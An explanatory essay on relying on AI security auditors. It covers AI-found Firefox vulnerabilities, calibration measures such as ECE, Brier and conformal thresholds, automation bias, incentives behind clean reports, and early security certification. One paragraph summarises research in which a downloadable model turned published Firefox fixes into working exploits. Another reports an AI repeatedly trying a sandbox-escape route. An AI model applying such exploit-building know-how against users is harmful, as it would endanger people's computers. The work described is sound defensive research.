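A few hard-to-find vulnerabilities are enough to keep repeated scans from finding everything. Suppose a program has 100 vulnerabilities, of which 80 are easy to find and 20 are hard. Each scan finds 70% of the remaining easy ones and 2% of the remaining hard ones. After four scans, about 19 are left, nearly all of them hard. The next six scans together find fewer than three, leaving about 16. Someone who saw the reports become almost clean would naturally think that the program had few vulnerabilities left, even though the scans had found nearly all the easy ones and few of the hard ones.

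A better auditor may find many more vulnerabilities than the last one did. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mythos, the next model, found 271, although Mozilla had by then also built a much better system for directing the search. In November, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Cyber, had helped find another 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws*, 2026). That is about as many high-severity flaws as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

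People kept finding flaws in the months between. Mozilla's July security notice for Firefox 153 individually lists 17 high-severity flaws (Mozilla, 2026). Its August notice for Firefox 154 lists another 16 (Mozilla, 2026), and Amy Burnett of OpenAI reported four of those 16. Mozilla grouped most of its own discoveries separately at the time, so outsiders probably reported nearly all 33.

None of this refutes the second premise. Some of these flaws may have entered Firefox after the April scan, and others may lie in code that Mythos never examined. Mozilla acknowledged in May that it had not found all of Firefox's hidden bugs, and that its scans mostly covered files and functions chosen in advance. So the April scan certainly did not exhaust Firefox's flaws, but it might still be possible to find them all.

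The number of fixes is still far above its old level. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). Four weeks later Firefox 161 fixed another 110, according to OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 161* (2026). Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla now gives each memory-safety bug it finds its own entry in the CVE register instead of grouping many under one number, so CVE counts from before and after the change are not comparable. April's total of 423 fixes is a count of individual bugs, so it is a fairer comparison for the autumn figures. The autumn rate may be somewhat lower than April's, but it is still many times the rate of 2025. Better models and more searching could keep the number of fixes high even while the number of remaining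 flaws falls, so the trend alone cannot show whether fewer flaws remain.

The third premise can stop being true after a while. Suppose Firefox has 500 vulnerabilities, programmers add ten a month, and scans and repairs remove a fifth of those present each month. At first the repairs remove about 100 a month and the total drops quickly. But the scans find fewer flaws as fewer remain, and the total settles at about 50, where repairs remove ten a month and programmers add ten. To lower it further, Mozilla would have to find a larger share of the flaws or add fewer. It planned in May to scan each change as it entered the code, which could do both. Mozilla also warned in April that the growing use of AI to write software might produce programs too complex for people to understand, with bugs that become harder to find as fast as the auditors improve. Repairs can also fail or add new flaws.

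A repair protects nobody until users install it, and publishing it can help attackers in the meantime. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. The model worked out flaws from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. For about $1,000 of computing, it could produce a web page that read the files of anyone who visited it. Mozilla has shortened the delay by moving to a faster release cycle in September and shipping security fixes for Firefox every week from mid-October to late November. But finding flaws faster also gives attackers more published fixes to study.

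Researchers had several times escaped Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer, by tampering with objects that the browser's own code relies on. Mozilla froze those objects so that nothing could alter them, instead of repairing each flaw separately. According to Mozilla's logs, the AI later tried this route many times and failed. This kind of change blocks attacks through flaws that no auditor has found, and it continues to work against better models.

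A more modest version of Mozilla's argument is convincing. Attackers have long had an advantage because they could spend months looking for one flaw, while defenders had to find them all. If defenders remove everything that current models can find easily, attackers with the same models will have to work much harder, even if many other flaws remain. This works only if defenders get each new model first and repeat the search with it. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort in the spring, far more than the electricity company could assign to its website.

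## When a model's stated confidence can be believed

To judge how far a clean report should lower the estimate of risk, the electricity company's manager needs to know how often the auditor misses flaws. It would be easier to ask the auditor for its confidence. A language model will readily give a figure, such as 90% confidence that the bills page is secure, but the figure is useful only if claims made with 90% confidence turn out to be true about 90% of the time.

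### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often its verdicts are right. It differs from accuracy, which is the share of verdicts that are right regardless of stated confidence, and from discrimination, which is the ability to rank risky code above safe code.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts verdicts into groups by stated confidence, typically ten, and averages the gap between confidence and results:

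ECE = sum over all groups of (verdicts in the group ÷ all verdicts) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose an auditor gives 100 verdicts at 90% confidence and 60 of them are right. All the verdicts have the same confidence, so they form one group, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

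Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

In the example, the Brier score is (60 × 0.1² + 40 × 0.9²) ÷ 100 = 0.33. Zero is perfect on both measures. An auditor that answered "50%" every time would have a Brier score of 0.25, so these confident verdicts score worse than having no opinion.

If the auditor had stated 60% each time, its ECE would have been zero, but nobody could have used its answers to decide what to review. The next table compares three invented auditors on 100 files, of which 60 are safe and 40 vulnerable. The manager can review only 40 files and picks those with the lowest ratings.

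| Auditor | Stated chance that a file is safe | ECE | Brier score | Vulnerable files among the 40 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for every file | 0 | 0.240 | 16 on average |
| B | 90% for 60 files (54 are safe), 15% for the other 40 (6 are safe) | 0 | 0.105 | 34 |
| C | 99% and 80% for the same two groups | 0.31 | 0.279 | 34 |

Auditor A is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for choosing which files to review. Auditor C is badly calibrated but ranks files as well as B does. Ranking is commonly measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen safe file gets a better rating than a randomly chosen vulnerable one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 for A, no better than chance, and 0.875 for both B and C. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so inflating them all equally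 leaves it unchanged. On general tasks, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports models like C, whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but had a high ECE.

### How confident models were in insecure code

Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next on 100 Python tasks, each designed to invite a particular type of vulnerability. Each model wrote 20 programs per task at each of six settings for randomness, 12,000 in all. The researchers ran functional tests, which check that a program does its job, and then tried attacks. They counted a program as secure only if it passed every functional test and no attack worked. They obtained the models' confidence in four ways:

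| Method | Where the confidence figure comes from | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | The model states the chance that its code is secure | 0.46 (GPT), 0.25 (Gemini), 0.41 (Qwen) |
| Question after reasoning | The model first lists possible weaknesses, then states a figure | About 0.07 to 0.70, depending on model and setting |
| Token probabilities | The probabilities the model assigned to each piece of the code as it wrote it | About 0.80 (GPT and Gemini only) |
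| Repeated sampling | The share of the 20 programs for a task that passed the tests | About 0 |

The zero in the last row is an artefact, because the method takes its confidence from the test results it is supposed to predict. The 0.07 is also less impressive than it looks. GPT-4o-mini came close to it, with a Brier score of 0.12, at the highest randomness setting, where only 12.2% of its programs were secure. Giving every program a confidence of 12.2% would have scored slightly better, at 0.122 × 0.878 = 0.107.

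The researchers also measured "False Trust", the share of all code that was insecure even though the model had given it at least 80% confidence. Besides the small programs, they used 125 tasks in real C, Java, PHP and Python repositories, where the model read about a published CVE and wrote a patch for it.

| Model | False Trust, small programs | False Trust, repositories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9% | 83.2% |
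| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 38.3% | 73.9% |

The 33.9% is the share of all GPT-4o-mini's programs that were both insecure and rated 80% or higher, but the paper's discussion treats it as the chance that a program rated that highly is insecure. Only about 14% of the programs were secure, so even if all of those had received high ratings, at least 70% of the highly rated programs would have been insecure. In the repositories, 83.6% of GPT-4o-mini's patches were insecure, and it had rated nearly all of them at 80% or higher. A team that reviewed only the patches with lower ratings would have caught almost none of the insecure ones.

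These figures are hard to apply to an AI auditor. The models were assessing code they had just written, and the same gap in a model's knowledge may cause it to both create a weakness and overlook it. An auditor often examines other people's code, where it might make fewer errors or different ones.

The definition of "secure" is a bigger problem. The researchers told the model to assume that its code passed the functional tests, but they counted code that failed them as insecure. If a program contained no vulnerability but crashed because of a missing import, a model that correctly called it secure under that assumption would be marked wrong. This mattered a lot because 64% of GPT-4o-mini's small programs and 86% of Qwen's failed the functional tests. The researchers also counted patches that didn't compile as insecure. *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation* (2026) proposes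 a cleaner measure that counts only code that works but is insecure.

The paper also gives two different baselines for each model on the same small tasks. GPT-4o-mini's False Trust is 33.9% in one table and 16.9% in two others, and Qwen's is given as both 38.3% and 9.0%. The paper compares the repository results with the lower baselines, so GPT-4o-mini's False Trust rises by 66 percentage points. From the higher baseline, it rises by 49 points.

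The results for working code are more trustworthy. When Siddiq and colleagues left out small programs that failed their functional tests, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.15 for Gemini and 0.29 for Qwen. For patches that compiled, it was about 0.5 for all three, although some of those patches still failed functional tests. So the stated confidence was unreliable even without the broken code, though less so than the headline figures suggest. All three models are much less capable than those of late 2026, so these error rates shouldn't be applied to current auditors. Models also don't always make software seem safer than it is. In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) found that four older models tended to overstate the risk of known vulnerabilities.

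### Correcting the numbers

If an auditor is right 60% of the time when it states 90% confidence, a customer can read its 90% as 60%. Recalibration makes this correction systematically. It involves running the auditor on held-out cases, which have known answers and were not used to train it, and fitting a curve that maps stated confidence to how often the auditor was right. Temperature scaling fits one number, which makes all the confidences more or less extreme. Platt scaling fits two, so it can also shift them all up or down.

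Platt scaling seems to be a safer choice than temperature scaling for code. In a model that predicts which code changes will introduce bugs, Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 12% to 4%, while temperature scaling helped less, according to *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (2025). *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that temperature scaling sometimes raised the ECE, by up to 0.18.

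*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) notes that neither method changes the order of the ratings. Recalibration could therefore turn auditor C into auditor B, but it could not help A. It can even make a useless auditor look well calibrated. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) describes how Platt scaling moves uninformative scores to the average rate, which brings the ECE close to zero. A customer who sees a low ECE should also ask for the Brier score or the AUROC.

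A detector's risk scores can be accurate on average and still fail to distinguish a vulnerable function from its repaired version. *ObliVul* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector whose scores roughly matched the actual share of vulnerable functions, so temperature scaling made only minor corrections. But across 422 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, the detector gave the vulnerable version the higher score in only 64.9%. It scored both the same in 18.2% and gave the repaired version the higher score in 16.8%.

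Most of the effort in recalibration goes into preparing the held-out cases. Somebody must collect many pieces of code that resemble the customer's and establish which are vulnerable. Some of the code labeled safe will contain flaws that nobody has found, which makes the auditor's clean verdicts look more accurate than they are.

### Agreement between repeated runs

A customer can run the audit several times and see how often the verdict changes, instead of asking the model how sure it is. *Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction* (2026) had models classify the same code three times, and all three answers agreed in 8% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset.

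Agreement between repeated runs is useful evidence about a model's findings. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) ran five configurations of Claude five times each on ten small JavaScript projects. The reference list of flaws came from a static analyser sold by Snyk, their employer, so the study measures agreement with that product. Of the listed flaws that Claude found at least once, 85% turned up in all five runs, while half of its other reports appeared in only one.

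But the runs can all be wrong together. In one project, all 25 runs reported SQL injection in a function that only printed the command and never sent it to a database. In another, though, all 25 reported an SQL injection that was probably real, even though it was missing from Snyk's list. On the largest project, one configuration gave the same results in every run but always missed every flaw on the list that let an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder.

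A majority vote across repeated runs can be wrong, as an early experiment shows. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on Linux kernel code with a known flaw, having told it to report nothing rather than risk a false alarm. It found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66, so the most common answer was wrong. At that rate, a set of ten runs would miss the flaw entirely 43% of the time.

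Repetition also costs money and cannot reveal flaws that the tool never considers. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) ran the same scan ten times on an old version of Pillow, an image library for Python, at about $161 a run. Fixed rules first picked out 8,115 places in the code, and GPT-5-mini then judged each one. The ten runs flagged 243 places in total, but only 56 of them appeared in every run. People had since found 21 vulnerabilities in that version. A typical run reported one of them, and all ten together reported four. Only five had reached the model because the rules had excluded the other 16, so extra runs could not have found those.

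### Letting the auditor answer "don't know"

An auditor could give a verdict only when it is confident and leave the rest to a person. The verdicts it gives would be more reliable if it is right more often when it is more confident, but somebody would have to review all the other code. Tan and colleagues found that their detector made fewer errors on its more confident verdicts. However, they had adjusted each function's score by comparing the function with its repaired version, which an auditor searching for unknown flaws doesn't have.

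Models also seem to answer "unknown" too rarely. The model in the Pillow scans was allowed to, but did so for only 4 to 19 of the 8,115 places per run, even though it gave opposite verdicts on 509 of those places across the ten runs. *UncertaintyZoo* (2025) tested a range of uncertainty measures on vulnerability detection. For one generative model, several common measures were only weakly related to whether the verdict was right. Training may not help models much in judging when to withhold an answer. According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), models trained to do this improve mostly because their answers get better, and much less because they choose better when to withhold them.

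### Conformal methods

Conformal methods use past results to limit the rate of future errors. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) explains that these methods work with any model and produce a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For an auditor, the set might contain "vulnerable", "safe" or both, and a set with both amounts to "don't know".

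A supplier could use the same idea to limit misses. Suppose it has 99 functions known to be vulnerable, and the auditor gives each a different risk score. The supplier sets the threshold for flagging a function at the tenth-lowest of these scores. If a new vulnerable function is of the same kind as the 99, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 gaps below, between and above theirs. Ten of those gaps are below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is 10%. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) uses this kind of method to control the miss rate of camera-based fire alarms.

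The limit on misses holds however poor the auditor is, but a poor auditor raises more false alarms to meet it. If its scores had nothing to do with risk, it would have to flag about 90% of safe functions to keep misses at 10%.

Customers also need to check which errors a guarantee covers. The guarantee in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) limits wrong answers as a share of all cases, including those where the system gives no answer. An auditor that gave verdicts on 10 of 100 files and got 5 wrong would meet a 5% limit, even though half its verdicts were wrong. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) limits errors among the answers given, which is closer to what the recipient of a clean report wants to know.

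### When past code is a poor guide

Recalibration and conformal methods both assume that new code resembles the code used to set them up. To test what happens when it doesn't, Wang, Lenihan and Wang (2025), in *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization*, trained several older vulnerability detectors on C code from 2013 to 2020 and tried them on code from 2021 to 2023. The detectors' accuracy fell to between 12.5% and 15.6%.

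Flaws of the same type can change over time. In a flaw from 2012, a single function releases the same memory twice, a few lines apart. In CVE-2023-27537, a curl flaw, two threads running at the same time can each release the same memory. A detector that has learned to recognise the simpler pattern will probably miss the curl flaw, and may report the same confidence as before.

The researchers' own conformal tool, Prom, flagged all the detectors' wrong verdicts on the newer code. However, about 86% of the verdicts were wrong, so a tool that flagged everything would have done equally well. More usefully, experts needed to relabel at most 5% of the flagged cases to retrain the detectors and bring average accuracy back to 72.5%. Current AI auditors learn from far more code than these detectors did and may cope better with change, but their suppliers would have to show that they do.

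A confidence figure can also become unreliable when the programming language changes. Suppose an auditor attaches 80% confidence to its clean verdicts, which are right 95% of the time for Python and 65% for PHP. The auditor will look perfectly calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of clean verdicts for each language, but a company whose website is written in PHP would be relying on a figure 15 points too high. A new type of flaw may have no past cases, and then any confidence figure is a guess. Code written by an adversary is the hardest case, because its author can make it unlike the code the supplier tested the auditor on.

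### A verdict with miss rates

A supplier can avoid many of these problems by reporting how often its auditor missed known flaws in tests, instead of asking the model how sure it is. The verdict on the electricity company's website could then read as follows (the figures are invented):

> On 1 December 2026 an AI auditor examined version 3.8 of the customer website, within the attached scope and threat model, and reported no vulnerabilities. In November 2026 we tested the same auditor, with the same settings, on other PHP websites with known flaws. It missed 2 of 50 SQL injection flaws (4%; plausible range 1–13%) and 15 of 50 missing ownership checks (30%; plausible range 19–44%). We have not tested it on flaws in password resets, so this report gives no assurance about them. Undiscovered flaws may be harder to find than those in our tests.

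The word "secure" does not appear. The manager can use the 30% miss rate to work out how much the report should lower the estimated risk of a flaw like the one on the bills page. The ranges matter because 50 cases is a small sample, and the true miss rate for ownership checks could easily be 40%.

Miss rates have to be stated separately for each type of flaw because they vary so much. In the study by Tal and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 at its "high" setting found all the SQL injection flaws on the reference list, half of those that exposed files outside a permitted folder, and 8% of the missing limits on resource use. Its overall recall was 68%, so a verdict that stated only a 32% miss rate would have put the rate far too high for SQL injection and far too low for missing limits.

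The rates apply only to the auditor that the supplier tested. If the supplier changes the model, its instructions or the time it spends on each scan, the supplier has to measure the rates again.

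## Why people rely too much on a clean report

Including miss rates with the verdict does not help if the electricity company's manager sees "reported no vulnerabilities" and cancels the manual review. The manager might mistake the report for stronger evidence than it is. Or the manager might understand the report and cancel the review anyway, because any flaws it found would delay the launch. Clearer reports and a better order of work can reduce mistakes, but they do little about bad incentives, which need other remedies.

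### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It causes errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong alarm or instruction, as when a developer rewrites sound code because of a false alarm. It also causes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because no alarm came. A clean report encourages this second kind of error, as when a reviewer skips the bills page because the auditor did not flag it.

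In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes a classic experiment that measured both. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that needed a response. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges never did. Of the 100 events, the aid announced 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong recommendation for the other six.

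| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations (65%), although the gauges contradicted them.

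The aid improved results overall, but it made students far more likely to miss events it did not announce. This happened even though they underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. People can know that a tool misses things and still stop looking for what it missed, so printing a miss rate on a clean report may not be enough.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives some explanations from Skitka and her colleagues for why people rely too much on computers. People prefer whatever takes the least thought, and they make less effort when they share a task, even with a computer. They also tend to defer to a machine they believe is smarter than they are. Experience does not reliably prevent this. In simulated flights, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, but said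 afterwards that such a warning alone would not justify doing so.

Later findings are more mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing tasks close to their own work showed much weaker bias or none, so the students' figures are probably too high for professional security reviewers.

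Researchers also give errors of omission too little attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment on errors of commission, in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, could not assess errors of omission.

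Outside the laboratory, people rarely learn of their omissions, because a miss usually stays hidden until somebody attacks the flaw or happens to find it. Suppose 100 websites like the electricity company's get clean reports, of which 36 are wrong, as in the earlier calculation, and attackers exploit a tenth of the flawed sites within a year. Even if every victim notices, only three or four reports will be exposed as wrong that year. The auditor will seem right about 96% of the time although it is right only 64% of the time, so experience will lead its customers to trust it more.

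### Programmers and reviewers who work with AI

Early evidence of misplaced confidence came from people writing code. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 33 people, mostly students, an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model of the time, while 14 others worked without one. On four of five tasks, the people with the assistant wrote insecure code more often. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a milder result from an experiment by Sandoval and others, in which an assistant led to only 10% more security bugs.

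Much of the overconfidence may have little to do with AI. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), no participant wrote fully secure code, with or without GitHub's Copilot assistant, yet most were confident in their code. On one task, three people without Copilot and one with it admitted their solution was insecure. Copilot had no statistically significant effect on these self-assessments.

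A reviewer who reads someone else's code alongside an AI's report is in a situation closer to the one at the electricity company. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers wrote 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. Some developers started from a review by GPT-4, which on average listed 42% of the problems. They ended up with a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked alone. If they had searched for the remaining problems as successfully as the others did, they would probably have found about 71% (the AI's 42% plus half of the other 58%), or somewhat less if the problems the AI missed were also harder for people. They mostly commented on the lines the AI had flagged, and they were no faster or more confident than the developers who worked alone.

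The planted problems concerned code quality in general, not security, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The experiment also provides little evidence about clean reports, because only two of the 72 reviews started from one. In that report, GPT-4 listed no problems in a program that contained four.

AI auditors can also rely too much on a clean report from another tool. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models audit C and C++ functions with notes from a static analyser, and falsified some of the notes. Some false notes reported that repaired code lacked a safety check (false alarms), and others reported that vulnerable code contained one (false assurances). With false assurances, the models' detection rate for vulnerabilities was up to 19 percentage points lower than with true notes about the same operations. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the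 11 model configurations. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

The model could usually recognise false assurances when asked to check each claim separately, rejecting 76% of them. Telling models to be suspicious of the notes did not reliably help, but showing deepseek-chat the results of the separate check raised its accuracy on code with false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved by half as much, which could have been chance. On the electricity company's website, a note that the bills page checks ownership might stop a second auditor from looking for that check. A company that gives its second auditor the first auditor's clean report may therefore lose much of the benefit of a second opinion.

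### Who gains from a clean report

*Systematically Evaluating Vulnerability Detectors* (Ami, 2025) reports interviews with 20 developers, managers and engineers about static analysers. Nearly all said they would rather have false alarms than misses. One, who works on car sensors, said of a false negative, "that one is going to kill you". Yet only this participant's team had tested analysers thoroughly before choosing one. The team had narrowed 10 to 15 products down to four and tried those on its own benchmark. Six others had chosen by popularity, documentation or ease of use, and four by familiarity.

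People rely too much on a clean report partly because of poor judgement. Participants relied on analysers and manual review to catch each other's misses, usually without measuring either. One said they did not check for misses because "no one ever reports about false negatives". The interviews also contain plenty of evidence about incentives.

Developers want to ship their software, and one participant described bypassing the analyser's tests under extreme pressure because the security team would otherwise have withheld its approval.

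Managers want to meet deadlines, and they want a record of diligence in case something goes wrong. In one case, managers skipped two analysers on a minor fix, and a vulnerability that went undetected cost millions. Another participant's company serves the government and has to block a release if its security team finds a vulnerability. The rule protects the public, but it also makes a more thorough audit more likely to delay a release.

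A buyer comparing several software suppliers can ask each for a clean report in minutes. Studying their long lists of repaired flaws would take weeks, and might unfairly favour the supplier that had looked least for flaws, because its list would probably be the shortest.

The vendor of an AI auditor has mixed interests. It sells reassurance, but it can also advertise the real flaws its auditor finds, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do. A miss that nobody notices does the vendor no harm. Even academic toolmakers seldom count misses. In the survey by Hermann and colleagues, 182 papers showed that an analyser could detect vulnerabilities, but only 39 measured recall. The pressure to reassure is greater when the company under examination pays the fee, as it does with many certifiers.

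Suppose the website has one serious flaw. Attackers have a 10% chance of exploiting it within a year, and a successful attack would cost €2 million in total. The table shows what each party can expect to lose if an accurate report lists the flaw or a clean report misses it (the figures are invented).

| Who bears the cost | After an accurate report | After a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | €3,000 (weekend work, a missed deadline) | 10% × €10,000 = €1,000 |
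| Manager | €10,000 (a late launch) | 10% × €50,000 = €5,000 |
| Buyer | €4,000 (weeks of extra checks) | 10% × €20,000 = €2,000 |
| Auditor's vendor | €5,000 (a dispute, perhaps a lost customer) | 10% × €20,000 = €2,000 |
| The company's owners and customers | €20,000 (the repair) | 10% × €1.9 million = €190,000 |
| Total | €42,000 | €200,000 |

The developer, manager, buyer and vendor are each better off with the clean report, although it costs everyone combined almost five times as much as the accurate one. They can end up with it without lying or even knowing about the flaw, just by favouring the auditor that finishes sooner or examines less year after year. The manager would prefer the accurate report if a breach cost the manager personally more than €100,000, because 10% of that is more than the cost of a late launch. Liability could raise that personal cost, but a clean report on file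 may lower it by helping the manager argue that nobody could have known.

### Why distrust is also dangerous

Too little trust also leaves flaws in place. People learn to ignore a tool that keeps raising false alarms, and overlook its real findings. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites earlier research in which false alarms often harmed trust and performance more than misses did. Developers of smart contracts, programs that handle money on a blockchain, sometimes dismiss critical alerts because of frequent false alarms, according to *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?* (2026). One participant in Ami's study had given up on analysers that produced nothing but false alarms.

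People can also distrust AI when its work is no worse. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed 111 students and 14 professionals two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities and asked which was better. AI had written every patch, but the researchers then falsely told participants that a human had written one in each pair and let them choose again. Most participants ignored this information, though there were signs that some switched to the supposedly human patch. A team with this bias could reject a sound patch and leave the vulnerability open for longer.

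An extra check that replaces nothing, like the Mythos scan of curl, can only help, apart from the time it takes. Even Skitka's students, who relied on their aid too much, did better with it than without it. AI output also doesn't always make people lazy. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a trial at Meta in which reviewers took longer when they saw fixes written by AI, because they felt responsible for checking them.

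### When a clean report replaces a review

Whether a clean report does harm depends largely on whether it replaces human review. Suppose a manual review of the electricity company's website would find 70% of the serious flaws, and the reviewer and the AI auditor miss flaws independently of each other. The table shows the share of these flaws that at least one of them would find.

| What happens to the manual review | If the auditor finds 70% | If the auditor finds 40% |
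|---|---|---|
| It goes ahead in full | 91% | 82% |
| It becomes half as effective | 80.5% | 61% |
| The manager cancels it | 70% | 40% |

Without an AI audit, the company would find 70% of the flaws. With the better auditor, it would find at least that many even if the audit replaced the review completely, but with the weaker one, it would find fewer once the review became half as effective. Since recall varies by type of flaw, the same auditor can be a good replacement for a reviewer on SQL injection and a bad one on missing ownership checks. Even the better auditor can produce false assurance. If its audit replaces the review but the company thinks both took place, the company will expect to have missed 9% of the flaws when it has missed 30%.

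Human review is declining in places where AI review is growing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that set out to double its output with AI. The share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

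Public code shows a similar pattern. In open-source AI research projects on GitHub, human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines in June 2026 than in early 2024. The rate fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes made with AI and to 46% for other changes, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated changes received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. Among human-written changes, those from unfamiliar contributors still receive the closest attention. But according to *On Autopilot?* (2026), about 80% of AI-assisted changes from people who did not own the code were merged without an explicit review.

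These figures do not show that clean reports caused the decline. AI also writes a great deal of code, so the same number of reviewers will give each change less attention whatever an AI review finds. The company study found no sudden drop in quality as measured by reversals and follow-up fixes, but these measures reveal little about flaws that nobody has noticed. Late in the study, however, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review, deliberately replacing human review for those changes.

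The effect of a missing AI warning is harder to measure when a person still reviews the code. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) quotes a practitioner who feared that reviewers would think "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". The experiment by Tufano and colleagues supports this worry, since developers who started from the AI's list found few of the problems missing from it.

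Replacing human review with an AI audit does more damage if developers have already left security to the review stage. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 engineers, found that those who use AI assistants think about security less while writing code and more while reviewing it. If an AI then does the reviewing, nobody may think about security at all. Reviewing skills can also fade. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) argues, from practitioners' published views, that people learn to review by reviewing, so a company that automates the work may end up with staff who do it badly.

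Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code before seeing the AI's comments. That way, they search the whole program without knowing where the AI found nothing. But this takes at least as long as a review without AI, so a company that bought the AI auditor to save time has little incentive to do it.

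## What earlier security certificates were worth

Companies were buying clean security reports long before AI could write them. A security certificate is a statement, made for others to rely on, that software or an organisation meets a specified standard. Governments and industries have issued these certificates since the 1980s, and people have since learned how far many of them could be trusted.

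### The Orange Book

The US Department of Defense published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known from its cover as the Orange Book, in 1983. It graded operating systems from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system had to identify each user, let users control who could open their files, and keep a record of security-related events. A B1 system also had to label data, for example as secret or top secret, and enforce the labels even if users wanted to share the data more widely. For A1, the vendor had to verify the design mathematically.

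At first, government staff did the evaluations and charged the vendor nothing, so they had no customers to please. But the evaluations were slow. Microsoft released Windows NT 3.5 in September 1994 and obtained a C2 rating for it in July 1995, when the next version, NT 3.51, was already on sale. The evaluators had also examined NT 3.5 only on a computer with no network connection. Most buyers connected it to an office network, so they were using a configuration that nobody had rated. Microsoft obtained a C2 rating for a networked version, NT 4.0, only in late 1999, more than three years after releasing it.

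### Common Criteria and the vendor's security target

The Common Criteria, first published in 1996, replaced the Orange Book and similar European and Canadian standards. The vendor now pays a commercial laboratory to examine the product. A government body, such as Germany's BSI, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

The vendor writes the security target, the document on which everything else depends. It defines which parts of the product the laboratory will examine, which threats the product should resist, what the vendor assumes about the product's users and surroundings, and which security functions the vendor claims. Governments and industry groups publish standard sets of requirements, called protection profiles, that a vendor can adopt.

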